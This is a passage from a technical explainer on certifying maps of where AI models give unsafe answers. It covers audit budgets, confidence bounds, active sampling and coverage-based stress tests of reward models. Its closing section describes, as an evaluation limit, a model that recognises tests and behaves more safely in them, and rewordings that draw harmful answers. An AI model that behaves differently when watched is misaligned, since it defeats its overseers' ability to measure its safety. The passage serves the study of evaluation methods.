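| 1,500 | 0.20% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 8% |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 26% |

A reasonable split is 12,000 queries for the map and 3,000 for the audit. Half of the audit prompts could come from ordinary use and half from an even spread over the region marked safe. If no prompts fail, each half gives an upper limit of 0.20% on its failure rate at 95% confidence, or 0.25% if both limits must hold together at that confidence. People should check at least some of the verdicts, because the audit cannot reveal errors that the judge also made when labeling prompts for the map. An evaluator who redraws the map after seeing the results needs new prompts for the next audit.

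The actively chosen queries cannot replace these fresh ones because they cluster near the boundary, so they don't represent any group of users, and because the map was fitted to them. In a cell where η is exactly 1/2, the majority verdict of 20 answers agrees with 59% of those answers on average, but with only 50% of new ones. Weighting the queries can correct for clustering if every point had a known chance of selection, but under a line search most points on the map have no chance of being selected.

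### Certifying a map with active queries

Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues try to certify a map while still choosing most queries actively. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026), they simulate a race between two drones and map the starting conditions from which a drone flown by a trained controller overtakes the other and reaches a gate safely. They vary two to four of the simulation's 12 state variables.

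The method starts with a pool of 4,000 or 8,000 random, unlabelled starting conditions. It repeatedly labels the one where the current map seems most likely to be wrong, usually near the boundary, and refits the map. The guarantee relies on compression, meaning that if a few labelled points determine the final map, the rest of the pool can serve as a test set. Because the rest of the pool has no labels, the method estimates the map's errors there and corrects the estimates using about 100 separate points that are drawn at random and labelled.

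With roughly 90% confidence, the upper limits on the map's error rate were about 0.10 with two varying coordinates, 0.17 with three and 0.21 with four. Most of each limit is an allowance for mistakes in the estimated errors. Deglurkar and colleagues set this allowance in advance at 0.08, 0.15 and 0.20 respectively. Testing the map on fresh labelled points could easily have given a lower limit. With two coordinates, the method used 112 labelled points for the correction. By the ordinary binomial formula, 112 fresh points would give a lower limit if the map misclassified no more than six. Deglurkar and colleagues also reuse the same 112 points after every refit, arguing that these points have little influence on the map.

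The study also compares boundary sampling with random sampling, using ten random seeds per setting. Both needed similar numbers of labels and guaranteed nearly the same limits, 0.169 and 0.171 with three coordinates. But boundary sampling tended to produce maps with fewer errors, both inside and outside the region marked safe.

### What coverage can certify

Evaluators sometimes report how much of a map their search has covered. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, examine what such a figure can guarantee. They test models that score the steps of a mathematical argument, and search for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. They search with MAP-Elites, the method Munshi and colleagues used for their maps of unsafe behaviour.

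In one experiment, Shihab and Afrin made an artificial map of 576 cells and gave each a known severity, with a maximum of 1. They then ran the search and reduced the severity of every cell it reached to 0.017, as if a developer had repaired the cell.

| Share of cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

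Shihab and Afrin prove that coverage can bound the average severity and the share of bad cells, but not the severity of the worst cell, so raising coverage from 55% to 82% gave no bound on the worst case. Even the bounds that coverage can give require a valid upper bound on severity for each covered cell, and visiting a cell without finding a failure doesn't provide one. For example, GPT-5-Mini's map had 72% of its cells filled and none above 0.5, which is weak evidence about prompts that the search never tried.

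A limit on the worst case needs an assumption about steepness. If the severity is at most ε at every checked point, changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no possible input is further than r from a checked point, then the worst severity is at most

ε + L·r.

As an illustration, Shihab and Afrin applied this formula to their measurements from a real scoring model. The result stayed at 0.48 until they had checked all 25 cells of their grid, although the worst failure they had found was 0.294.

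The formula's requirements are just as hard to meet on the example map. Every point is within 0.028 of the centre of one of the 625 cells. If η is at most 1% at the centre of every cell marked safe and its slope is at most 2.5, then η is at most 8% anywhere in those cells. But 15,000 queries can certify the 1% bound at no more than 50 of these centres.

### What no audit covers

An audit's result applies only to the source of its prompts, and a user who searches for unsafe answers is a different source. Angell and colleagues' results show that rewording can make a request far more likely to draw a harmful answer, and a random sample of ordinary prompts would almost never include the worst wordings. The result is also limited by features of the prompts that the coordinates leave out. If the prompts are all in English, or all lack a system prompt, the result does not cover other languages or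 instructions, however evenly the prompts cover u and v. The result also applies only to the version tested, since retraining can move the boundary, as it did in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment. After an update, the evaluator can audit the old map against the new model with 3,000 queries and redraw it if disagreements have become more common. Test recognition is harder to deal with. If a model recognises tests and behaves more safely in them, the map and the audit will match but both will be wrong about ordinary use, and a larger budget would not expose the error. Prompts copied from real use may be harder for the model to recognise as a test, but the audit cannot show whether the model recognised them.
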